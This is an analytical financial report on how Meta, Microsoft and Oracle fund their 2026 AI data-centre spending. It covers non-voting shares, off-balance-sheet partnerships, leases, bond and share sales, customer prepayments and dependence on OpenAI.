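The board has approved the plan, and Zuckerberg's investment companies, which hold 56.1% of the votes, gave written consent on 20 October. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), there will be no shareholder meeting or further vote. The change takes effect on 19 January 2027, so the plan will bring in no cash in 2026. Meta expects to sell Class C shares "from time to time" once the change takes effect, but it has not announced a sale.

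#### How much control the plan protects

Zuckerberg's voting majority was not in immediate danger. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost it. The filing's figures show how such an estimate could be reached. The consenting companies own 315.8 million Class B shares, with 3.16 billion votes. If these are 56.1% of the total, there are about 5.63 billion votes, and Zuckerberg's 60.6% is 3.41 billion. His share would fall to half when the total reached 6.82 billion, so Meta could sell about 1.19 billion new Class A shares before then. At a price of about $590, those shares would raise $700 billion.

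At that price, a sale of $100 billion would have these effects:

| | Before the sale | $100 billion of Class A | $100 billion of Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's share of the votes | 60.6% | 58.8% | 60.6% |
| Zuckerberg's share of the company | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

Either sale reduces existing shareholders' ownership of Meta, but selling the new class leaves the distribution of votes unchanged. Buyers may pay less for shares without votes, in which case Meta would have to sell more of them to raise the same sum. Meta hopes a large market, with more than 2.5 billion Class C shares from the first day, will keep the discount small.

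The plan also lets Zuckerberg raise cash for himself. Once the shares are issued, half of his stake will be in Class C shares, which he could sell without losing any votes, though an agreement with Meta limits how fast he can sell them. California is considering a wealth tax that could cost him about $12 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* that he had asked in August for 20 new shares for each existing one. That would have put about 95% of his stake into shares he could sell while keeping control. The committee called the request "excessive".

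Two pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware on 27 October to block the plan. They say the committee's members were not independent of Zuckerberg, and that he "bullied" the committee into terms that let him sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once. If they win, Meta could still borrow. It could also sell Class A shares if Zuckerberg changed his mind.

The committee also noted that Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money for the same purpose. It wanted Meta to secure capital "before competitors saturate various funding options", though it said Meta had enough for its current needs. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC the next day that demand for capital far exceeded supply.

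#### The fall in October

Meta's shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, after its results showed revenue above forecasts, but had fallen 7% by the close the next day. Phillips attributed the fall to growing concern about data centre spending. Meta had raised the low end of its capex forecast and given no figure for 2027, saying only that it would "continue investing aggressively". Phillips also noted that a share sale could dilute existing holders. The New Mexico penalty, made public only hours before the results, may have added to the fall. The $2.1 billion deficit can't have been the main reason, since Meta had almost forty times as much in reserve.

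### A data centre partnership, step by step

Meta has also found investors to help pay for data centres it will use. It owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. It has committed to invest 20% of the cost and, once the sites are ready, will lease the one in Texas from 2028 and the one in Louisiana from 2029.

In such a partnership, a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company with its own bank account and debts, owns the project. Investors buy part of the vehicle or lend to it, and they get their money back from the tenant's rent. If the vehicle can't pay, its lenders can claim its buildings and contracts, but not the tenant's other property unless the tenant has given a guarantee. A tenant that does not control the vehicle leaves the vehicle's debt off its own balance sheet.

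Of the expected cost, Meta contributes $8.2 billion and outside investors $32.8 billion. The vehicle uses this money to pay for construction, so Meta's capex excludes the outside investors' share, which equals almost a quarter of the capex Meta plans for 2026.

Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's own 20% would count as capex. Accountants normally treat cash put into a company the investor does not control as an investment, which would leave it out of both capex and free cash flow. If Meta instead contributes land or unfinished buildings, it has already paid for them through its capex.

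When the sites open, Meta starts paying rent, which reduces its free cash flow under either type of lease. Rent on an operating lease lowers operating cash flow, and Meta counts the principal payments on a finance lease as capex. As a part-owner, Meta receives a fifth of what the vehicle pays out.

The example below compares the partnership with two ways of building the same sites alone. It assumes that both sites open together, that Meta uses them for 20 years, that outside investors earn 7% a year and that Meta could borrow at 5.5%. It leaves out tax, running costs, interest during construction and the value of the buildings at the end. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

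| | Meta pays with its own cash | Meta borrows 80% | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow during construction | −41 | −41 | 0 to −8 |
| Yearly payments to lenders or outside investors | 0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Total Meta pays, including construction | 41 | 63 | 70 |

The partnership saves Meta at least $33 billion in free cash flow during construction. In return, Meta pays $3.1 billion a year for 20 years, all of which lowers free cash flow. If Meta had borrowed instead, only the interest would lower it, starting at $1.8 billion a year and shrinking as Meta repaid the loan. The partnership also costs $7 billion more than borrowing in this example, because the investors want a higher return than Meta's lenders.

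#### Who bears the loss if Meta leaves

That extra cost makes sense if the investors take on some of Meta's risk. How much they take on depends on how long Meta must keep paying rent and whether it has guaranteed the buildings' value.

Suppose Meta's lease lets it leave after a few years, and the sites are then worth $10 billion less than the partners still need to recover. If the partners share losses in proportion to what they put in, the result in billions of dollars is:

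| | Meta loses | Outside investors lose |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 2 | 8 |
| Meta guarantees up to $5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Meta guarantees the full value | 10 | 0 |

If Meta guarantees up to $5 billion, it pays the vehicle that amount and then bears a fifth of the remaining loss. A lease that Meta can't end for 20 years works much like a full guarantee, because Meta must keep paying even if it doesn't use the buildings. Meta could also lose more than the first row shows if most of the outside money is debt, since a vehicle's owners take losses before its lenders do.

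#### Shared risk or hidden debt

The structure makes the most sense when the lease is short and the guarantee small. Meta then gets buildings while keeping its own cash free for chips, and it can leave if its AI products disappoint. Being able to leave is worth more to Meta than to Amazon or Alphabet, because Meta has no cloud customers to fill an empty site.

Critics think such vehicles make a company's finances look healthier than they are. The Financial Times reported that technology groups including Meta had moved tens of billions of dollars of projects off their balance sheets in this way, and warned that the structure can obscure who will pay if demand for data centres is lower than expected. Adding the outside investors' $32.8 billion to Meta's June long-term debt would raise it by 39%, to $116.5 billion.

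Whether the partnership's debt belongs on Meta's balance sheet depends on the terms that decide who bears any losses. If Meta can leave cheaply, the debt is effectively not Meta's, and investors earn their higher return by taking the risk. If Meta has promised to cover their losses, they have in effect lent to Meta, which is paying extra mainly to keep the loan off its balance sheet. Investors accept a lower return when they have more protection, so Meta can't get cheap financing and also pass on most of the risk.

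Meta had $28.7 billion of liabilities for ordinary leases in June. The Texas and Louisiana leases will add to the lease liabilities on its balance sheet when they begin in 2028 and 2029, but only for the years of rent that Meta is reasonably certain to be committed to.

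## Microsoft: free cash flow that stayed positive

While Amazon, Alphabet and Meta ran deficits, Microsoft had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to September 2026. Its operations generated $58.0 billion and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It paid more for these assets than Meta did, so low spending can't be the whole explanation. The table splits Microsoft's lead over each company into the two parts of the free cash flow formula, in billions of dollars:

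| Compared with | Higher operating cash flow | Lower cash capex | Lead in free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15.6 | 36.5 | 52.1 |
| Alphabet | 15.7 | 12.0 | 27.7 |
| Meta | 25.2 | −4.5 | 20.7 |

Lower capital spending explains most of Microsoft's lead over Amazon in free cash flow. Higher operating cash flow explains more than half of its lead over Alphabet and all of its lead over Meta.

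### Software profits and Azure

Microsoft turned 63 cents of every dollar of revenue into operating cash, much of it from software it had already written. In the June quarter, the division that sold Office, LinkedIn and business applications had an operating margin of 58%, according to Microsoft (2026). That works out to about $22 billion in operating income, more than half of the company's total. Microsoft has since combined Office and its Azure cloud business into one reporting segment, so outsiders can no longer make this calculation.

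Küstür (2026) reported in *Microsoft’un geliri 92,3 milyar dolara çıktı* that Azure grew by 48%, to $33.2 billion. It accounted for about three-quarters of Microsoft's revenue growth. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed a 29% rise in operating cash flow to strong cloud billings and collections.

The software profits look like the more durable support. Revenue from the business version of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Office, rose 17%, though the number of paid seats rose only 5%. Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells with Office, needs computing power every time someone uses it, so software now requires more capex. But revenue from Windows licences for new PCs and from devices fell 22%, and Microsoft expects it to fall about 35% in the December quarter.

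Microsoft forecasts that Azure will grow 49% to 50% in the December quarter and says customers want more capacity than it can supply. This growth raises operating cash flow, but it also raises capex. Part of the September quarter's growth needed no new equipment, though, because engineers found underused processors that Microsoft could rent out. Hood said the next quarter's forecast depends on finding more underused capacity, which is hard to predict.

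### How leasing keeps spending out of free cash flow

Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion for the quarter, including $7.4 billion of finance leases that it will pay for over many years. Without the leases, capex was $37.8 billion. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash, and the extra $1.6 billion was probably for equipment that had arrived earlier.

The next table compares three quarters, in billions of dollars. The figures for September 2025 come partly from VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls.

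| Quarter to | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 45.1 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Capex including finance leases | 34.9 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| Cash capex | 19.4 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Free cash flow | 25.7 | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| Operating cash flow minus capex including leases | 10.2 | 14.4 | 12.8 |

Microsoft's capex including leases rose 30% over the year, but its cash capex doubled. 王 reported that Microsoft attributed the difference to the timing of payments and a smaller share of finance leases. The share of its capex going to short-lived assets such as processors rose from half to about three-quarters over the year. Because its finance leases are mainly for large data centre sites, this shift means Microsoft pays for more of its capex immediately.

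Subtracting the finance leases as well would still leave $12.8 billion. They made the surplus larger but did not create it.

Operating leases, the ordinary kind, stay out of capex altogether. Suppose Microsoft can buy a $7.4 billion site or lease it for 15 years, with interest of 5% built into the rent. Leaving out tax, the effects in billions of dollars are:

| | Buy with cash | Finance lease | Operating lease |
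|---|---|---|---|
| Capex that Microsoft announces | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Free cash flow in the first year | −7.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Free cash flow over 15 years | −7.4 | −3.3 | −10.7 |

Microsoft pays $10.7 billion under either lease, but free cash flow excludes the $7.4 billion of principal on the finance lease. Both leases avoid a large upfront payment, but an operating lease eventually reduces free cash flow by more than buying the site would have.

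### Why the 2026 plan fell from $190 billion to $170 billion

Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so calendar 2026 contains the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027. Adding the quarters gives the plan for the calendar year, in billions of dollars:

| Calendar quarter | Microsoft's name for it | Capex including finance leases |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Q3 of fiscal 2026 | 31.9 |
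| April to June | Q4 of fiscal 2026 | 41.0 |
| July to September | Q1 of fiscal 2027 | 45.2 |
| October to December | Q2 of fiscal 2027 | about 52 (planned) |
| Total | | about 170 |

*Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026) mistakenly gives the $170 billion as a plan for the fiscal year. Microsoft expects to spend about $97 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone, and more in the second.

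In April, Microsoft announced capital spending of $190 billion for calendar 2026. In July it lowered the figure to $175 billion, so press reports give both numbers. Its building plans had not changed. The figure fell because Microsoft now assumes that its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15, which changed how it classifies leases.

A lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly define as 75% or more. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. More of Microsoft's new leases therefore count as operating leases, which cut its planned capex by $15 billion. The change saves no cash and will reduce free cash flow over the years.

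Microsoft cut its capex plan to $170 billion in October because of the late deliveries that had also kept September-quarter capex below the planned $50 billion. It expects the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027. The October plan would still be about $185 billion under the accounting Microsoft used in April.

Although the delay alone probably saved little cash, it is possible to test how far the surplus depends on leases and late deliveries together. In the table below, each row adds to the one before it, in billions of dollars:

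| | Free cash flow, September quarter |
|---|---|
| As reported | 18.6 |
| Microsoft buys what it took on finance leases | 11.2 |
| The late capacity arrives and Microsoft pays cash for it | 6.4 |
| Microsoft also buys half of the $15 billion of reclassified leases | −1.1 |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes the reclassified leases begin evenly over the second half of 2026. It is also a severe test, because Microsoft's competitors lease data centres too. Still, it suggests that software profits alone would not have kept Microsoft's free cash flow clearly positive if the company had bought all this capacity outright.

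Leasing will help Microsoft's free cash flow less as the rent comes due. By the end of June, the company had signed $329.1 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun, up from $196.6 billion, according to Rivkin's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)*. They start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for up to 20 years, The Star reported, though some depend on unmet conditions. If the average term is 15 years, the payments will total about $22 billion a year once all the leases have begun. Higher operating lease payments already held back operating cash flow in the June quarter.

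### Dearer components and a larger fleet

In its April plan, Microsoft attributed $25 billion to higher component prices, which is more than its free cash flow in the September quarter. Hood said the price increases mainly affect short-lived equipment, which made up about two-thirds of capex at the time. If they affect only that equipment, Microsoft is paying about 25% more for the same equipment.

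Microsoft also has far more equipment to replace than it used to. The servers, networking equipment and software on its balance sheet grew from $61 billion in mid-2022 to $191 billion, the Financial Times reported in May. If this equipment lasts six years on average and costs the same to replace, Microsoft would have to spend about $32 billion a year just to maintain its capacity, compared with $10 billion for the equipment it had in 2022.

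Hood told investors in July that Microsoft could respond to weaker demand by slowing its purchases of processors, which have short lead times. That would save cash quickly, since processors and similar equipment make up most of its capex. Microsoft could do less about leases it has already signed.

### Dividends, buybacks and a bond

Microsoft paid shareholders $10.2 billion in the September quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1*. Its free cash flow exceeded that by $8.4 billion. Subtracting all the capex it announced, including leases, would still have left $2.6 billion.

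The payout was slightly below the $10.7 billion of a year earlier. Dividends totaled $24 billion in fiscal 2025, so they probably made up more than $6 billion of the payout, leaving up to about $4 billion for buybacks. Amazon and Alphabet bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026.

Microsoft returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2026. Its free cash flow in the first and last quarters alone was $45.3 billion. Writing in July 2026, Murugaboopathy and Dogra found that free cash flow had also covered Microsoft's payouts in the latest fiscal year for which it had filed accounts.

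Microsoft nevertheless sold $25 billion of bonds on 29 October, the day after its results. It was its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years, according to Azhar (2026) in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*. Hood had told investors that Microsoft would raise outside money when terms were attractive, to add to the cash from its business and "preserve financial flexibility".

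Microsoft's stated purpose for the bond proceeds is broad. 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026) reports that they are for general corporate purposes, which may include capex, working capital, acquisitions, buybacks and repaying debt. Microsoft has $4 billion of older bonds to repay in February 2027. Repaying them from the proceeds would leave $21 billion, which equals about two quarters of payouts to shareholders, or less than half of the capex Microsoft plans for the December quarter.

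### What the $677 billion backlog is worth

Microsoft's backlog from business customers was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year. Microsoft expects to earn about 30% of it, or roughly $203 billion, within twelve months. The part due after that grew 98%.

OpenAI accounts for much of the increase. It agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, as VectorShift noted. Microsoft's backlog then rose from $392 billion in September to $625 billion in December. According to statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, OpenAI made up 45% of the December figure, or about $281 billion.

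Microsoft did not give OpenAI's share of its backlog in its September results, but its July figures allow an estimate. The backlog was $678 billion in June, and the part from other customers had grown 25% in a year. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* puts the total backlog a year earlier at $368 billion. Even if none of that came from OpenAI, other customers accounted for at most $460 billion in June 2026, so OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion, or 32%. If OpenAI had made no large new commitments since December, its share was at most about 41%.

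The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI can pay Microsoft. On the October call, an analyst at Goldman Sachs put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue. That is about $10 billion a quarter, or $41 billion a year, more than OpenAI's reported annual revenue rate in April. Unless its revenue has grown a lot since then, OpenAI needs money from investors to pay Microsoft.

The rest of the backlog is safer. All of the backlog's growth in the June quarter came from customers other than the leading AI developers. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in October that a few customers buying a lot of capacity did not amount to a business, and that he would rather wait for many companies to adopt AI than sell to large buyers at too low a price.

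The contracts last 2.3 years on average, much less than most of the servers and buildings needed to fulfil them. When an analyst raised this mismatch in January, management replied that customers had already booked most of the AI processors it was buying, often for the processors' whole useful life. Those bookings protect Microsoft's spending on processors if the customers pay, but some of its data centre leases run for up to 20 years.

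### Whether a negative quarter is still coming

By September, Microsoft had not had the quarter of negative free cash flow that analysts predicted in May. Its free cash flow in the June quarter was about $6 billion higher than the $13.4 billion they had since forecast.

Microsoft's free cash flow could fall close to zero in the December quarter. Operating cash flow fell by about a fifth between the September and December quarters of 2025, to $35.8 billion. If it grows 29% from a year earlier, as it did in the September quarter, it will reach about $46 billion. Microsoft plans about $52 billion of capex including leases. In the last two quarters, its cash capex was $5 billion to $6 billion less than its announced capex. The same gap would put cash capex at $46 billion to $47 billion, about as much as operating cash flow.

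The May forecast may therefore still prove right. Microsoft expects positive free cash flow for fiscal 2027 as a whole, which allows for a quarter with a deficit. If free cash flow is near zero in a quarter, Microsoft will have to pay that quarter's dividends and buybacks from its reserves or from the money it has just borrowed.

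## Oracle: capital spending funded by debt and new shares

Oracle could not have built at its current pace without outside money, whereas Microsoft sold bonds while its free cash flow was still positive. In fiscal 2026, which ended in May, Oracle's operations generated $32.0 billion in cash, about as much as Meta's generate in a single quarter. Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex, leaving free cash flow of −$23.7 billion (Oracle, 2026).

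Murugaboopathy and Dogra found that Oracle's capex rose from 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022 to 174% in fiscal 2026. Most of the increase came in the final year. Capex was $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and exceeded Oracle's $50 billion target in fiscal 2026, according to Outlook Business.

The table shows twelve-month totals in billions of dollars. The figures for August 2025 come from AllMind's *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, and those for August 2026 are derived from Oracle's quarterly results.

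| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 21.5 | 27.4 | −5.9 |
| February 2026 | 23.5 | 48.2 | −24.7 |
| May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 |
| August 2026 | 47.0 | 75.7 | −28.7 |

Operating cash flow more than doubled in a year, and the deficit still grew almost fivefold.

Oracle also had less to fall back on than the other four companies. In August 2025, it held only $11 billion in cash and marketable securities. Buybacks had reduced its share count by a third over the previous ten years, at an average price of $55, but by that summer it was buying back just 440,000 shares a quarter, so cutting buybacks further would free up little cash.

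Oracle has kept its quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share, which costs about $1.5 billion with about 3 billion shares. Stopping it would have covered just over 25% of the latest quarterly deficit.

Job cuts could not close the gap either. In March, Oracle (2026) said that AI coding tools let it build more software with fewer people, and that it was reorganising its development teams into smaller groups. It gave no figure for job cuts. If each job costs $200,000 a year, cutting 10,000 jobs would save $2 billion, about 6% of the fiscal 2026 increase in capex.

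### Why one quarter brought in $23 billion

Oracle's operations generated $23.1 billion in cash from June to August 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2025 and equal to 72% of the total for fiscal 2026. Capital spending was $28.5 billion, so free cash flow was −$5.4 billion.

Almost half of the operating cash came from customers paying in advance. EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026) reported $11.4 billion of customer prepayments with a "significant financing component". Accountants use that term when a customer pays so far in advance that the payment works partly like a loan to the seller. Without the prepayments, operating cash flow would have been $11.7 billion, still 44% more than a year earlier, and the free cash outflow would have been $16.8 billion.

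Oracle can get customers to pay for GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. A customer can either pay Oracle up front to buy the GPUs or buy them itself and supply them to Oracle.

Take an invented order for $1 billion of GPUs that a customer will use for five years. If Oracle buys the GPUs with its own money, it earns $300 million a year after running costs. If the customer pays for them, Oracle earns only $60 million a year for housing and running them. Leaving out tax and interest, the effects in millions of dollars are:

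| | Oracle pays | Customer prepays | Customer supplies GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, year 1 | 300 | 1,060 | 60 |
| Capex, year 1 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Free cash flow, year 1 | −700 | 60 | 60 |
| Free cash flow, each of years 2 to 5 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Free cash flow over five years | 500 | 300 | 300 |

With a prepayment, operating cash flow rises to $1,060 million in the first year and falls to $60 million in the second, although the customer is using the same GPUs. Oracle avoids the large deficit at the start but gives up part of the income. It also keeps recording revenue from the prepayment for years after spending the cash.

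#### Whether it can happen again

By the end of May, the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts came to $75 billion. Future prepayments of that amount would last between six and seven quarters at the summer's pace. The actual prepayments must run out sooner, because the total includes hardware that customers supply, which brings in no cash.

Oracle signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the summer quarter and said they had no effect on its plans to raise capital, which suggests that customers or suppliers will again pay for much of the equipment (Oracle, 2026). Oracle can therefore expect more quarters like this one while it keeps signing such contracts, but its cash flow will lag behind its revenue when it stops.

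Oracle's operating cash flow also varies by season. OpenCapital's *Oracle ORCL Q4 2026 Annual earnings* (2026) gives operating cash flow of $14.6 billion for March to May, so Oracle generated only $9.3 billion in the two quarters from September 2025 to February 2026. If that amount grew by 44% this year, it would average less than $7 billion a quarter. Oracle plans capex of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027, or roughly $21 billion in each remaining quarter, so without prepayments it would run deficits of about $14 billion to $15 billion a quarter. Its results for September to November are due on 14 December.

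#### Two figures for capex

Oracle gave a second capex figure for the summer quarter, about $18 billion. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* describes it as the net cash outlay after customer prepayments. *Oracle, Capital Expenditure by Another Name* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes the $10.5 billion difference between the two figures to customer prepayments and supplier finance, which it calls new terms for old arrangements.

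The lower figure, $18 billion, is the amount Oracle had to fund itself for equipment, but it does not belong in the free cash flow calculation. Operating cash flow of $23.1 billion already includes the prepayments, so subtracting only $18 billion from it would count them twice and turn the deficit into a surplus of about $5 billion.

### Raising $70 billion in a year

In February, Oracle (2026) said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during calendar 2026, about half from debt and half from equity. By early November it had arranged about $70 billion:

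| When | What Oracle sold | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| February | Bonds | about 25 |
| February | Mandatory convertible preferred shares | about 5 |
| June to August | Common shares, sold gradually on the stock market | 20 |
| November | Common shares, sold at a fixed price | 10 |
| November | Bonds | 10 |
| Total | | about 70 |

Oracle announced only a combined total of $30 billion for February. The split between debt and equity follows from the $5 billion of equity it raised in all of fiscal 2026, since it had not yet begun to sell common shares. The total also assumes that the November sales closed on 4 November, as planned.

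The preferred shares, like Alphabet's, convert into common shares later. The bonds are unsecured, so bondholders have no claim on particular data centres if Oracle fails to pay.

Oracle kept to an even split between debt and equity, but it sold more bonds after saying in February, March and June that it did not expect to do so that year. The total was less of a surprise because Oracle had said in June that it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, and the share sales over the summer and the two November sales add up to that amount. Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) had questioned in February whether $50 billion would be enough, and it was not.

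#### A limit used up in five days

On 28 October, Oracle promised investors that it would raise at most $20 billion more through fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt. Hilary Maxson, its chief financial officer, called this "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle" (Ehsan, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, 2026). The following Monday, Oracle filed to raise the full $20 billion (Reuters, *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion*, 2026).

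Oracle therefore has no room left under its own limit until the middle of 2030. But the limit covers only new money from the capital markets, so Oracle can still refinance old debt, take credit from suppliers, accept prepayments and sign leases.

Oracle's cash should last through fiscal 2027. It had $36.4 billion at the end of August, and the November sales would bring that to about $56 billion. Oracle would end the year with $20 billion to $25 billion after capex and dividends if it receives no more prepayments and its operations generate about $34 billion over the remaining three quarters, 44% more than in the last three quarters of fiscal 2026. Fiscal 2028 is harder to fund because Oracle expects capex to stay near its peak.

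#### What shareholders gave up

In the November sale, Oracle issued 86.2 million shares at $116 each, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). That is about 3% of the shares it had in the spring. If it sold the summer's $20 billion of shares at an average price of $125 to $175, it issued another 114 million to 160 million, or 4% to 5.5%. The preferred shares will probably add about 1% more when they convert.

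An investor who owned 1% of Oracle in the spring and bought no new shares would end up with about 0.92%. Alphabet's June sale of common shares raised slightly more money than all of Oracle's share sales that year, excluding preferred shares, but increased Alphabet's share count by only 0.7%.

Shares have an advantage over debt for a company in Oracle's position. Oracle must pay 7% to 8.65% a year on the November bonds, while the dividend on a share sold at $116 is $2 a year, or 1.7%, and Oracle can cut it.

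### OpenAI and Oracle's lenders

Oracle is building data centres under a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, the Financial Times reported. Oracle's backlog rose from about $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion three months later, an increase slightly larger than the contract, and has since reached $664 billion. If none of the OpenAI contract has yet turned into revenue, it makes up 45% of the current backlog.

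Spread over five years, the contract would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, about twice its reported annualized revenue in April. OpenAI also has to pay Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026 was $67.4 billion.

Oracle's lenders worry more about the risk that OpenAI fails than its shareholders need to. Shareholders gain if OpenAI prospers, which may make up for that risk. Lenders earn no extra interest if it prospers, so they care mainly about the chance of a loss large enough to stop Oracle from paying them.

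Suppose a company has ten equal customers, and each has a 10% chance of failing independently of the others. On average the company loses a tenth of its revenue, but the chance of losing at least half is only about 1 in 600. If it instead has one customer with the same 10% chance of failing, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing all its revenue is 1 in 10. Oracle is somewhere between these cases. It has other large cloud customers, including Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and xAI, but several of them depend on the same AI boom as OpenAI and could run into trouble at the same time.

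News about OpenAI already moves Oracle's shares. The weekend before the February fundraising, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Oracle responded that Monday, saying it was "highly confident" in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments, Axios reported. Oracle's shares closed down 2.5% that day.

Demand for Oracle's existing GPUs suggests that it could find other users for at least some of the capacity. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told analysts in September that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use. When contracts for older GPUs ended during the summer, Oracle renewed them or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, and most of those GPUs were at least four years old. But it was reselling a small amount of capacity during a shortage. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have whole campuses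 to fill, possibly after demand had weakened.

#### Data centres that Oracle does not own

Oracle has also used off-balance-sheet structures for these data centres, according to the Financial Times. As with Meta's partnerships, other investors pay to build them and Oracle rents them. By the end of August, Oracle had signed $288 billion of leases that had not yet begun and were not on its balance sheet, nearly all of them for data centres.

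Meta leases buildings for its own use, but Oracle rents many of its buildings to serve other companies. Oracle normally owes the rent whether or not those customers pay. If the leases last 15 years on average, the rent will be about $19 billion a year. That is more than half of the $35.6 billion that Oracle's operations generated in the year to August, excluding the summer's prepayments.

#### One step above junk

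In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Anything below that is considered speculative, or "junk". Moody's and Fitch were expected to rate the November bonds one step higher, at Baa2 and BBB, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026).

Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, some of its lenders would have to sell or stop buying, and its interest costs would rise just when it had debt to refinance. Oracle has made keeping that rating a priority, which helps explain why it raised half the money by selling shares at a low price. Investors were already nervous in October, when a quote for credit default swaps on Oracle's debt reached 2.95% a year.

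Oracle also aims for net debt, meaning borrowings minus cash, below 3.5 times its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) in fiscal 2029. In August, its net debt was about $89 billion, already less than three times its adjusted operating income over the previous four quarters. The target is therefore hard to meet only if it also counts leases, or if earnings are weaker than expected.

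### When cash flow might turn positive

In May, the Financial Times wrote that Oracle was not expected to have positive cash flow again until fiscal 2030. In October, Oracle said it expects free cash flow to turn positive sooner, in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028), and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026).

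Oracle makes an argument similar to Jassy's at Amazon. Maxson told analysts in September that soon after a project reaches full use, its free cash flow is "something like 100%" of its EBITDA after tax. This is less true of prepaid contracts, because Oracle received part of the cash years earlier. Her figure excludes the cost of replacing the chips.

The forecast for fiscal 2029 depends on both fast growth and a large fall in capex. Oracle (2026) is aiming for revenue of more than $225 billion in fiscal 2030, up from at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027. If revenue grew at a constant rate between those years, it would reach about $166 billion in fiscal 2029. Converting 47.5% of that into operating cash, as Oracle did in fiscal 2026, would produce $79 billion. To leave $30 billion of free cash flow, capex could be no more than $49 billion, about half of what Oracle plans to spend this year.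 If revenue reached each level a year later, the limit would be $28 billion.

The backlog supports the revenue part of Oracle's plan. Oracle expects to recognize 13% of it as revenue within twelve months and about half within three years. Excluding new contracts, that is about $86 billion in the first year and an average of $123 billion in each of the next two. Ehsan considers this the strongest part of the plan, provided the customers pay.

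He considers the financing the weakest part. Prepayments, customer-supplied hardware and supplier credit reduce the cash Oracle needs now, but they also shift obligations to its partners and make it more dependent on a few large AI customers. If demand for AI weakened, Oracle could lose new prepayments and existing income at the same time.

Oracle's capex may also be hard to forecast. After the backlog jumped in 2025, Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* predicted that annual capex would peak at $88 billion by fiscal 2030, with three years of negative free cash flow. Oracle now plans to spend more than $88 billion in fiscal 2027. It will struggle to keep its promise to spend less after fiscal 2028 if customers still want more capacity and will not pay for the equipment themselves.

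### What happened to the shares

Oracle's shares fell 36% from the start of 2026 to 22 July. They lost 8.9% in after-hours trading in June, when the company forecast capex of up to $95 billion. Reuters attributed investors' concern to Oracle's reliance on OpenAI and its lack of a revenue base as deep as Microsoft's or Amazon's.

Oracle's shares were still down by about a third when it announced its financing limit on 28 October. They rose 10.7% that day, to $144.54, but lost the whole gain within two days. Alphabet's results may have contributed to the decline, since Alphabet's shares fell sharply on 29 October over similar worries. Oracle then priced its new shares at $116, 11.2% below the last close. That was about twice the average price it had paid in buybacks, but 59% below the previous year's high.

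## Bonds, leases and purchase commitments: what the companies owe

Oracle's November bond sale was one of five large bond sales in eight days. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion from 29 October to 5 November 2026, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). The total was roughly $67 billion, at about $1.12 to the euro.

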